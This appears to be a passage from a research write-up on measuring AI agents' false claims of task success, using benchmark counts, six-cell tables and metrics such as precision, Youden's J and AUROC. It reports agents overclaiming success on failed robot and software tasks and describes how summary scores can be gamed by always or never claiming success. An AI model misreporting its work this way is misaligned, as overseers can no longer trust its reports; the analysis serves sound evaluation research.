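*CodeActionBench* reports counts detailed enough to compare these choices. Its 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot include stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. Nine systems attempted each task three times, for 675 runs. The agents worked from camera images and contact feedback, without a depth sensor or the objects' true positions. After each run, a hidden verifier marked it as a pass or a fail.

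### Neither an error nor an admission

Of the 675 runs, 354 ended without a claim, almost never by the agent's choice. A limit on tool calls stopped 231 of them, a limit on robot time stopped 113, and eight ran out of clock time. One crashed, and in the other the agent called "done" but left out the true-or-false value.

The tool-call limit allowed 14 calls for each minute an expert would need for the task. A program counted as one call, however many robot actions it contained. The four systems that sent most of their calls as programs reached the limit in 6% of runs, and the other five reached it in 57%. Whether a run ended with a report therefore depended partly on how the agent grouped its commands, which is a different skill from judging whether a task is done.

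The published totals are enough to fill in all six cells for the nine systems combined.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success claim | 173 | 74 |
| Failure report | 2 | 72 |
| No claim | 9 | 345 |

Of the runs that ended without a claim, 97.5% failed, close to the 97.3% failure rate among runs where the agent explicitly reported failure. Someone who receives no report from one of these systems should therefore assume that the task isn't done. But this is the reader's inference. An agent cut off in the middle of a movement might have gone on to claim success, report failure or fix its mistake, and the record doesn't show which.

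*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a framework and a set of tasks for evaluating agents, also puts timeouts and unverified claims of success in separate categories in its rules for sorting failed runs.

### Two harnesses for the same model

Claude Opus 5 ran in two harnesses, and its results show how missing claims can distort a comparison.

| System | a: true success claims | b: overclaims | c: underclaims | d: correct failure reports | e: silent passes | f: silent failures |
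|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 54 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 36 | 13 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 18 |

Among failed runs that ended with a report, Opus falsely claimed success in 13 of 27 (48.1%) in the reference harness and 11 of 23 (47.8%) in Claude Code. Its overall overclaim rate is lower in Claude Code (26.8%, compared with 34.2% in the reference harness), but because the rates are nearly equal when Opus does report, this difference doesn't show that Claude Code makes it more candid about failure.

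The overclaim rate is the share of failed runs that end with a report, multiplied by the share of those reports that falsely claim success.

- Reference harness: 71.1% × 48.1% = 34.2%
- Claude Code: 56.1% × 47.8% = 26.8%

Claude Code has the lower rate because more of its failed runs hit a limit. Its robot moved for longer, a median of 58 seconds of simulated time compared with 45, and it reached the robot-time limit in 19 runs compared with 12.

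Silent failures lower the overclaim rate exactly as much as honest failure reports would.

### Dropping, relabeling or keeping silent runs

Claim-conditioned accuracy excludes runs that end without a claim and equals (a + d)/(a + b + c + d). Multiplying it by the share of runs with an explicit report gives correct reports per run, (a + d)/n. For Opus, this is 79.4% × 84.0% = 66.7% in the reference harness and 77.8% × 72.0% = 56.0% in Claude Code, a gap of 10.7 points. If Claude Code had produced reports as often as the reference harness, with its own accuracy unchanged, the gap would have been only 1.3 points.

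The term "claim-conditioned accuracy" is ambiguous because "claim" could mean only a claim of success. The term would then mean precision, a/(a+b), which is 73.5% in the reference harness and 73.2% in Claude Code. A paper that uses the term should include the formula.

Relabeling silent runs as failure reports gives very different results. The table compares the treatments for the three leading systems and for Claude Sonnet 5, which passed two of its 75 runs and made no claim in 70.

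| System | Accuracy with silent runs dropped | Accuracy with silence as a failure report | Correct reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 94.4% | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 79.4% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.8% | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reference harness | 80.0% | 96–99% | 5.3% |

Sonnet 5 becomes the most accurate of the four if ending without a claim counts as reporting failure, because nearly all of its runs ended that way and nearly all of them failed. Under this rule, an agent that failed every task without producing a report would score 100%. Sonnet's figure is a range because the published counts don't show whether its two passed runs ended with a claim.

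Relabeling silent runs as reported failures also creates underclaims that no agent made. In Claude Code, Opus reported failure on one of its 34 passed runs (2.9%). Adding the three passed runs that ended without a claim would raise that rate to 11.8%.

Keeping the third row avoids these problems, but readers then have to look at more than one number. The next table gives the main rates for all nine systems. Systems listed without a harness name used the reference harness.

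| System | Passed runs (of 75) | Runs with an explicit report | Overclaim rate | Claim-conditioned accuracy | Correct reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 55 | 96.0% | 15.0% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 84.0% | 34.2% | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 72.0% | 26.8% | 77.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 49.3% | 31.7% | 48.6% | 24.0% |
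| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 28.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 | 38.7% | 9.4% | 79.3% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 26.7% | 10.6% | 65.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 6.7% | 1.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |

Five systems have lower overclaim rates than Astra, and each of them ended at least 61% of its runs without a claim. Sonnet 5 has the lowest overclaim rate and the second-highest claim-conditioned accuracy, but that accuracy is calculated from five reports.

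The six systems below Opus passed 58 runs. At most five of these were silent, because nine silent runs passed in the whole benchmark and four of those were Opus's. The six systems therefore made at least 53 true success claims. They also made 47 overclaims and 32 correct failure reports, and their other 313 failed runs were silent. They overclaimed on 12% of all their failed runs, but on 59% of the failed runs that had a report.

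The same total narrows the possible range of Gemini 3.6 Flash's precision. Based on its row in the published results alone, its precision could be anywhere from zero to 44%, because all 15 of its passes could have been silent. The total limits it to at most five silent passes, so its precision must be between 34% and 44%.

### Bounds on the missing reports

An evaluator can see how much missing claims could affect a metric by calculating its lowest and highest possible values. The overclaim rate is lowest if no failed run without a claim is counted as claiming success, and highest if all of them are. Accuracy is lowest if every missing report is counted as wrong, and highest if every one is counted as right.

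| System | Range of overclaim rate | Range of accuracy over all 75 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 15–30% | 91–95% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 34–63% | 67–83% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27–71% | 56–84% |

However the missing claims are assigned, Astra has a lower overclaim rate than Opus in the reference harness. Astra's range overlaps slightly with that of Opus in Claude Code. Astra would have the higher rate only if all three of its silent failures were overclaims and no more than one of Claude Code's 18 were, which is possible but unlikely. The two Opus systems can't be ranked, because either could have the higher rate by a wide margin.

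Astra's lowest possible accuracy is above the highest possible accuracy of both Opus systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash (75%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (88%). In the other 32 of the 36 possible pairs, the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which system is more accurate. Grok 4.6 could be anywhere from 20% to 93% accurate, and Sonnet 5 anywhere from 5% to 99%.

These ranges cover only the uncertainty from missing reports, and chance adds further uncertainty. They also hold the outcomes fixed, as if the evaluator had asked each agent for a report at the moment the limit stopped it. With a higher limit, some agents would have finished the task, so the number of failed runs would have changed too.

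The true overclaim rates at the cut-off are probably in the lower part of each range. The agents were told to call "done" when the task was complete, so those still moving the robot at the limit had not yet reached that point. If asked for a verdict then, they would probably have claimed success less often than the agents that stopped by themselves. An evaluator could check this by reserving a final turn for a report, in which the robot can't move.

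### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical researchers have debated the same choices for tests that give no usable result. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of bladder cancer scans, about 15% of which were inconclusive. The scan was 99% accurate when those were left out, but only 84% of all results were correct. Medical researchers call the 84% figure effectiveness, which corresponds to correct reports per run. The test yield is the share of tests with a definite result, here 85%, and corresponds to the share of runs with an explicit report.

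Shinkins and colleagues distinguish missing or unreadable results from valid results that fall between positive and negative. They would put only the in-between results in the table's third row and list the missing or unreadable ones separately, with their causes. By that rule, a run with the status PARTIAL would stay in the table, and a run cut off by a limit would be listed separately.

It is better to keep runs with and without a claim in the same table, in separate rows, because the grader's verdict is available even for runs that were cut off, and ending without a claim is strongly related to that verdict. In *CodeActionBench*, 5% of passed runs and 70% of failed runs ended without a claim. A separate list of causes is still useful because it shows that nearly all of these runs had hit a limit.

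Shinkins and colleagues also describe grouping inconclusive results by what would happen to the patient next. Patients with an unclear bladder scan would need a further examination anyway, so an unclear scan counts as positive. Counting unclear scans this way lowers the scan's positive predictive value from 99% to 58%. A team that reruns every task without a success claim could use the same reasoning to plan its work. With Opus in Claude Code, it would rerun 34 of the 75 tasks, including four that had already passed. This grouping is useful for planning reruns, but it doesn't measure how well the agent judges its own work.

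#### Counting every missing result as wrong

The most cautious method is called intention to diagnose. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an inconclusive result counts as a false negative if the patient has the condition and as a false positive if not. For agents, a run that ends without a claim counts as an underclaim if the task succeeded and as an overclaim if it failed. Accuracy is then the number of correct reports divided by the total number of runs, and the overclaim rate is the highest that the missing claims allow.

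Schütz (2013) measured how counting unreadable scans changes the accuracy figures for CT scans of the heart's arteries. The thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, builds on a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. Its "Sechsfeldertafel" is a six-cell table like the one for agents. In 26 studies with 2,298 patients, sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that the test detects, fell from 98.2% with unreadable scans left out to 92.7% with the six-cell table and the cautious method.

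Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that counting missing results as wrong replaces one bias with another. They simulated studies in which 10% of results were missing for reasons unrelated to the condition or the result. Counting these as wrong made sensitivity and specificity each about 12% too low in relative terms. Dropping them gave nearly correct values.

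Dropping missing results does not distort sensitivity or specificity if, within each group (patients with the condition and patients without it), the missing results would have been positive as often as the recorded ones. It can still distort positive and negative predictive value if results are missing more often in one group than in the other, because dropping them changes how common the condition appears to be.

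Most of the *CodeActionBench* runs that end without a claim are failures, so dropping them would raise the success rate from 27% to 55%. Dropping them would also inflate claim-conditioned accuracy, because the agents judged their failed runs much less accurately than their passed ones.

This effect can be estimated by assuming that runs without a claim would have produced the same mix of reports as other runs with the same outcome. Opus would then be about 75.6% accurate over all 75 runs in the reference harness and 72.4% in Claude Code, compared with 79.4% and 77.8% over only the runs with a claim. Stahlmann and colleagues note that why results are missing can't be determined from the data alone, so an assumption like this needs support from evidence about how the runs ended. Here it may be too pessimistic, because agents that hit a limit had not yet declared the task done.

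### Accuracy on attempted questions

Machine-learning researchers report a similar pair of figures in selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. The figures are coverage, which is the share of questions the model attempted, and accuracy on those questions. A model that declines the questions it is least sure of should become more accurate as its coverage falls.

That trade-off doesn't appear in the robot results. Astra made explicit reports in 96% of runs and was 94% accurate, while GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 28% and was 57% accurate. The tool-call limit ended 52 of Sol's 75 attempts, so Sol wasn't choosing which runs to report on by confidence. A low share of reports indicates caution only if the agent could have reported and chose not to.

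The comparison also depends on what counts as the question. If the question is whether the run passed, a failure report is an answer, and accuracy on attempted questions is claim-conditioned accuracy. If the question is the task itself, a failure report is closer to declining to answer, and accuracy on attempted questions is precision. For Opus in the reference harness, claim-conditioned accuracy is 79.4% and precision is 73.5%.

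### Reports on mathematical proofs

Missing reports were rare in *AutoformBench*, the Lean benchmark. Nine models each attempted 341 proofs, for 3,069 runs, and 2,969 final reports are on record, so 100 runs have none. Of the recorded reports, 2,959 matched the grader and the other ten falsely claimed success.

The set-up made missing reports unlikely. An agent that stopped without a report received a reminder to finish the proof or continue working. The software also reserved the last tenth of each run's $200 budget for up to three closing turns, so an agent that ran out of money for the proof could still describe how far it had got. Few runs needed this reserve, since only 42 of the 1,369 failures used up their budget.

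Of the 100 missing reports, 98 belong to Claude Fable 5. All 243 of its recorded reports were correct, which gives it a claim-conditioned accuracy of 100%, but they cover only 71% of its runs. Fable failed 160 runs, and it is unknown how many of those lack a report. If all 98 runs without a report failed and would have ended in success claims, its overclaim rate would be 61% instead of zero.

*AutoformBench* classifies all 160 of Fable's failures as cases where the model gave up, so budget limits can't explain the missing reports. Fable may have stopped without a report despite the reminder, or the records may be incomplete. The other eight models are missing only two reports in total, and their combined overclaim rate is between 0.8% and 1.0% however those two are counted.

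The agreement applies only to final reports. If an agent reported a problem as unsolved before it had used a tenth of its budget, the software normally rejected the report and prompted the agent to keep working. This happened in 835 runs, 118 of which later produced an accepted proof. The early reports accurately described the state of the proof, but in those 118 runs they were a poor guide to whether the agent could finish it.

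Without the rule, those 118 runs would have ended as failures with correct failure reports. The success rate would have been 52% instead of 55%, and the agreement between the reports and the grader would have been almost the same. An agent can therefore have high claim-conditioned accuracy and still give up too early.

### Does a proof checker explain the agreement?

The choice of models can't explain why reports were so much better in *AutoformBench*. Opus 5, which was tested on both benchmarks, failed 130 of the proof tasks and claimed success on none of them, but on the robot tasks it claimed success in about half of the failed runs that ended with a report. Its higher reasoning setting for the proofs may account for some of the difference. Both benchmarks gave agents an explicit way to report failure.

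Access to a proof checker is a likely reason, because the Lean compiler flags every step that is missing or invalid. The grader applies nearly the same test, but also checks that the agent hasn't changed the theorem or assumed something it should have proved. A robot agent, by contrast, has to decide from camera images whether a mug is hanging on its hook.

The two kinds of work also fail in different ways. An unfinished proof is visibly incomplete because it still contains the word "sorry", a placeholder the agent has to replace. In 97% of the failed proof runs, the agent gave up. A robot, however, can leave a shoe slightly out of position in a scene that otherwise looks finished.

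A direct test would remove the checker and count the false claims of success. *AutoformBench* removes the checker but reports only how many problems the agents solved. On a panel of 72 problems, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 with all its tools and one when it had no way to run Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and four without Lean. Without a compiler to consult, the two agents therefore failed on 71 and 68 problems. If their final reports on those failures claimed success much more often than usual, the checker would be the main reason such reports are usually accurate. If the agents still reported failure, something else, such as the visible placeholders, would be keeping their reports accurate.

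Experiments on other tasks suggest that checking helps. In the mechanical-design study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the overclaim rate was 98% without measurements and 14% when models had to see them first. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared matched pairs of runs by agents that use software tools, with and without a check that the requested change had taken place. The check raised the average score for correct final claims by 0.28 over 144 pairs, and by 0.52 over 27 pairs in which the change had been only partly made.

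The GPT model in that study showed no improvement. It received the check's results and could use them, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid the false claims the check would have caught. Accurate reports can therefore come from a good check or from cautious reporting, and the published *AutoformBench* results don't separate the two.

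## Comparing models that succeed and claim at different rates

Two models attempting the same tasks can differ in how often they pass, how often they claim success and how often those claims are true. These rates constrain one another, so the models' overclaim rates may differ because one succeeds more often, rather than because they report differently.

### Rates that can't all match

COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims can be true. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score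 with the same precision in each group must have unequal error rates.

Chouldechova's equation carries over to agents, with a passed run in place of a reoffense. Let s be the success rate, t the share of passed runs that end in a success claim, and q the precision. The overclaim rate o is then

o = t × s/(1 − s) × (1 − q)/q

This is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged. In the court data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the share of reoffenders detected were the same for both groups, this difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

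Now take two agents that claim every success (t = 100%) and whose claims are true 90% of the time.

| Per 100 runs | Agent that passes 50% | Agent that passes 85% |
|---|---|---|
| True success claims | 50 | 85 |
| False success claims | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Failed runs | 50 | 15 |
| Overclaim rate | 11% | 63% |

A user who reads "done" has equal reason to believe either agent, yet one overclaims on a nearly six times larger share of its failures than the other does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have the same precision only if it overclaimed on all of its failures.

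The mechanical-design agents of Rodrigues and colleagues nearly fit this pattern. The tool loop and the checker pipeline had almost the same precision, but the tool loop's overclaim rate was twice as high, mostly because it succeeded more often.

Models with unequal success rates therefore can't generally match on all of t, precision and overclaim rate. The useful exception is a pair of models that never overclaim, because both have 100% precision and an overclaim rate of zero whatever their success rates. Otherwise, when two models with unequal success rates have equal precision, an evaluator should expect them to differ in t or overclaim rate, and that difference alone is not evidence that one of them is less candid.

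### Different failures in the denominator

Dividing by failed runs removes the direct effect of how often a model fails, but not the effect of which tasks it fails.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed easy runs | 200 | 5 |
| Overclaims on those | 40 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| Failed hard runs | 50 | 45 |
| Overclaims on those | 30 (60%) | 27 (60%) |
| Overall overclaim rate | 70/250 = 28% | 28/50 = 56% |

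The agents report identically at each level of difficulty. The stronger agent's overall rate is twice as high because 90% of its failures are on hard tasks, compared with 20% for the weaker agent. The bias can also favor the stronger agent. In the AppWorld runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, overclaims were most common on easy tasks, so a stronger agent that failed mostly on hard tasks would look better than it is.

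Differences between domains have the same effect. In Advani's data, overclaim rates were about 47% in airline and retail service and 3% in telecom. A model with these rates would have an overall rate of 43% if a tenth of its failures were in telecom, and 25% if half were.

Agents given the same tasks can still have overclaim rates that describe quite different collections of failures, even when they run the same model. *CodeActionBench* uses one fixed starting scene per task for all nine systems. Claude Opus 5 had similar success rates in two harnesses, passing 37 of 75 runs across 25 tasks in the reference harness and 34 in Claude Code. In the reference harness, 18 of its 38 failed runs came from the six tasks it never solved. In Claude Code, 33 of its 41 failed runs came from the 11 tasks it never solved.

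### Adjusting for the task mix

The most direct remedy is to compare two models only on tasks that both failed. This holds the set of tasks constant but discards a lot of data. On the OSWorld desktop tasks, the three-stage agent of Kumar and colleagues failed 71 tasks and UI-TARS failed 248, so the restriction would remove at least 177 of UI-TARS's failures (71%). The remaining tasks are ones that even the stronger agent failed, so the result may not hold for more ordinary failures.

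When models attempt each task several times, "both failed" can mean that both failed every attempt or that each failed at least once. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its *CodeActionBench* runs, but only nine of those were on tasks it never solved, so requiring both models to fail every attempt would leave at most three tasks for any comparison with Astra. Requiring each model to fail at least once keeps more tasks, but the evaluator then has to give each task equal weight for both models. Otherwise, a task that one model failed three times and the other once would count more for the first model, and the models would again be compared on different mixes of tasks.

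Stratification keeps more of the data by comparing overclaim rates within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. In the invented example, it correctly shows that the two agents have equal overclaim rates, 20% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. The difficulty labels should come from outside the comparison, for example the time an expert needs or the success rates of other models. If "easy" meant "the stronger agent passed", that agent would have no easy failures to compare.

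Stratifying can leave groups too small to give reliable rates. The stronger agent's 20% on easy tasks comes from only five runs. Some groups can also be empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five scenarios in the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, so stratifying those reviews by scenario would leave only two on which to compare it.

An evaluator who wants a single figure can apply the same weights to both agents' rates. Epidemiologists use this method, called direct standardization, to compare death rates between populations with different ages. If w is the weight on easy tasks, the adjusted overclaim rate is

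w × (rate on failed easy runs) + (1 − w) × (rate on failed hard runs)

With equal weights, both invented agents have an adjusted rate of 40%. But the ranking can depend on the weights when neither model is better at every difficulty level. Suppose model A overclaims on 20% of easy failures and 60% of hard ones, and model B on 30% and 50%. With 80% of the weight on easy tasks, A's adjusted rate is 28% and B's is 34%. With 20% of the weight on easy tasks, A's rate rises to 52% and B's to 46%, so B ranks better. Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, and publish the rate for each difficulty level so that readers can apply their own weights.

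Reweighting also magnifies the noise in small groups. With equal weights, the stronger agent's five failures on easy tasks count as much as its 45 failures on hard tasks. One more overclaim among the five would raise its adjusted rate from 40% to 50%.

For precision, the evaluator reweights the numbers of true and false claims per run, then divides true claims by all claims. Averaging the precision of each group would ignore how many claims the agent makes in it. If the stronger agent claims every success, 400 of its 428 claims on the benchmark are true (93%). For a user whose tasks are half easy and half hard, the same agent would make about 54 true and 27 false claims per 100 runs, a precision of 67%.

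### A claim as a threshold on confidence

Even with identical tasks, an agent may have a high overclaim rate either because it cannot tell that it failed or because it claims success readily despite signs of failure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, can help separate these explanations. It treats the agent as if it had a level of confidence at the end of each run and claimed success whenever that level passed a threshold.

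The table applies this to an invented agent that passes 60 of 100 runs. Only the threshold changes between rows.

| Claims success when confidence is at least | True claims | False claims | Share of passed runs claimed (t) | Overclaim rate (o) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 4 | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| 70% | 48 | 12 | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 57 | 24 | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

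Plotting t against o for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Becoming more or less willing to claim success moves the agent along its curve, while getting better at telling success from failure raises the curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the agent's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen passed run than for a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information, 1 if it separates passed and failed runs perfectly, and about 0.81 for this agent.

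An ordinary confusion matrix gives only one point on the curve. If one agent has a higher t and a lower o than another, its claims separate success from failure better at that point. If both its t and its o are higher, it may be worse at judging its work or may have a lower threshold for claiming success. An evaluator needs a graded measure of confidence to tell which.

#### Confidence before, during and after a run

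*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such measures for three models that attempted 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. For each model, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt would pass. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during the run, and after it could inspect the finished code. In another version, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving the final estimate.

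| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates were much too high and barely distinguished good work from bad. Seeing the finished code didn't help, and AUROC was slightly lower after the run than before for all three models. That drop could be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after.

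During the runs, confidence fell without becoming more informative. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was somewhat larger on runs that passed (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. With a threshold of 50%, the later estimates would produce far fewer overclaims, but also far fewer true claims.

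The bug-hunting instruction shows how an overclaim rate can mislead. Across the three models, it cut the share of failed runs given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. If agents claimed success at that threshold, the overclaim rate would fall by 27 points. But the instruction lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on passed runs and 12 on failed ones, so GPT became less willing to claim success but almost no better at telling failed runs from passed ones. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates from GPT by statistically rescaling its original ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed runs than on passed ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), which suggests some gain in their ability to tell the two apart, but neither difference is statistically significant.

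The estimates came from a second agent that reviewed the work, so they aren't quite the working agent's own reports. All three models date from 2025, but the distinction between shifting and separating doesn't depend on the models. *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged, although it may change precision at a fixed threshold.

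A model with a low curve may still have information about its failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted success from models' internal activity as well as from their output probabilities. An internal method had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and environment. The internal activity of these models evidently contains some information about the outcome that doesn't reach their output.

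### How task performance affects self-judgment

Psychologists who study metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, ran into the same comparison problem with people. Fleming and Lau distinguish sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from bias, which is the overall level of confidence (*How to measure metacognition*, 2014). They also describe efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to how well the person performs the task.

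A measure of efficiency is needed because task performance limits sensitivity. Someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice test is right half the time but has no way of knowing which answers were right. The same person will appear to have better self-knowledge on an easier test.

The effect is large. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures, using three datasets with 970 participants in total to see how the measures respond to difficulty. The human equivalent of AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. Dividing it by the value expected from a person's task performance removed most of the effect but overcorrected, so people scored slightly lower on easy tasks. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analyzed data from 6,912 people and found no measure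 fully independent of performance.

These corrections don't transfer easily to agents. They rely on a theory of two-choice tasks that predicts how well an ideal observer could judge its own answers, and no equivalent prediction exists for repairing a software bug. An evaluator could instead choose tasks so that each agent passes about half of its set, but the agents would then have different tasks, and the problem of task mix would return.

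Agents may not follow the human pattern. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench*, Claude Code's overclaim rate rose with its success rate. If it reported success on every task it passed, its claims separated passes from failures less well as its success rate rose.

Good self-judgment also can't fully replace competence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much accuracy models gain by answering only the half of the questions they are most confident about. Models with more informative confidence gained more, but their final accuracy depended on their starting accuracy. A user might still do better with a strong model that judges itself poorly.

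### Summary scores and their loopholes

A single score for the whole table is convenient for a leaderboard. The usual scores need a table with two rows, so using them means merging failure reports and silent runs into one "no success claim" row.

- Agreement is the share of runs that either pass with a success claim or fail without one, (a+d+f)/n.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and t, or 2a/(2a+b+c+e). It ignores failures that the agent did not claim as successes.
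- The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between claim and outcome when both are coded as zero or one.
- Youden's J is t minus the overclaim rate.

An agent that always claims success has an agreement equal to its success rate. If it succeeds in 90% of its runs, its agreement is 90% and its F1 is 95%. An agent that never claims success also has an agreement of 90% if it fails in 90% of its runs. Both strategies have a J of zero at every success rate, as does claiming at random. The Matthews correlation is undefined for an agent that always or never claims success, but evaluators usually set it to zero.

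The OSWorld counts show that this loophole matters for real agents.

| | Agreement | F1 | Matthews correlation | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage agent, as run | 75.9% | 86.0% | 0.03 | 2 points |
| Three-stage agent, if it always claimed success | 80.3% | 89.1% | 0 | 0 points |
| UI-TARS, as run | 62.6% | 58.7% | 0.35 | 37 points |
| UI-TARS, if it never claimed success | 68.7% | 0% | 0 | 0 points |

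Instead of judging its work, the three-stage agent would have higher agreement if it always claimed success, and UI-TARS would if it never did. Always claiming success would also raise the three-stage agent's F1.

#### What J rewards

The three-stage agent's J depends on how the evaluator codes its 20 correct refusals of impossible tasks. J is 2 points if the evaluator counts them as passed runs without a success claim, which lowers t. It is about 9 points if the evaluator leaves the refusals out, and about 10 if the table includes only feasible tasks. All three values are far from UI-TARS's J.

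UI-TARS's 37 points are less impressive than they look because they come mostly from the 147 runs that hit the step limit, 132 of which failed. A user can still learn something from the missing claim in those runs, but that information comes from the step limit.

An agent can also get a high J just by recognizing hard tasks. The stronger invented agent passed 395 of 400 easy tasks and 5 of 50 hard ones. If it claimed success on every easy task and no hard one, without checking its work, t would be 99%, the overclaim rate 10% and J 89 points. J would be zero within each group of tasks. To learn whether an agent checks its work, an evaluator should therefore calculate J separately for each level of difficulty.

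Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the Matthews correlation to J. Their case is strongest when successes are rare. An agent that passes 2% of its runs and claims success on 95% of its successes and 5% of its failures has a J of 90 points, although only 28% of its claims are true. Its Matthews correlation is 0.50. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review, explains that the Matthews correlation combines J with a second quantity that includes precision, so poor precision lowers it.

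The Matthews correlation's sensitivity to precision is a drawback when comparing models, because precision depends on the success rate. With t at 80% and the overclaim rate at 30%, the Matthews correlation is 0.50 for an agent that passes half its runs and 0.35 for one that passes 90%, while J is 50 points for both. J is therefore better for comparing how claims respond to outcomes, but the Matthews correlation is more useful for warning users about the claims they will see. For yes-or-no claims without graded confidence, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, so it adds no information beyond J.

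#### Selecting systems by score

Loopholes in a score matter more once developers use it to choose between systems. The harness searches by Chen, Hayashi and colleagues had a worse result in customer service than on command-line tasks. The harness from the search that rewarded only correct stops stopped correctly on eight of 32 new blocked tasks, no better than the original. It completed nine of 32 new feasible tasks, while the original and the harness from the two-sided search each completed 19. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

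The same researchers found that an agent can get credit for a report its harness wrote. In one test on command-line tasks, the harness, which is the software around the model, wrote the required notice of abandonment. A scorer that looked only for the notice would have credited 53 of 64 runs, although the agent had written none of the notices. Evaluators who score claims should therefore record which component produced each one.

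### Putting a price on errors

Expected cost avoids the need for one all-purpose score by asking what the errors cost a particular user. Suppose the user accepts every success claim and inspects every other run. If F is the cost of accepting a false claim and h the cost of an inspection, the cost per run is

F × b/n + h × (1 − (a+b)/n)

Over 361 tasks, the three-stage agent costs 64F + 30h and UI-TARS costs 118F + 147h. The three-stage agent is therefore cheaper at any prices F and h, although its J is 35 points lower. Including the cost of redoing failed work would increase the difference, because the three-stage agent failed 71 tasks and UI-TARS failed 248.

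Comparing costs can also show whether an agent's claims are worth reading. A user of the three-stage agent could accept all its work uninspected, which costs 71F, or inspect all of it, which costs 361h. Using its claims to decide what to inspect costs less than either option only if a false claim costs between 4.3 and 5.2 times as much as an inspection. For GPT-6 Astra on the robot tasks, the range is about 1.1 to 19 times, so its claims would be useful to many more people.

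The best threshold also depends on the costs of a false claim and an inspection. For the agent in the confidence table, a threshold of 70% gives the lowest total cost when a false claim costs twice as much as an inspection, and 90% does when it costs five times as much. A developer who can set these costs after seeing the results can therefore make an agent that claims success too readily, or one that claims it too rarely, look best. Benchmarks should publish overclaims per run and the share of runs with a success claim, which are enough for readers to calculate the total using their own costs.

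### Which rate answers which question

A fair comparison also requires giving each model the same step and time limits, because silent failures lower the overclaim rate. The cell letters below refer to the six-cell table.

| Question | Numerator | Denominator | Fair comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
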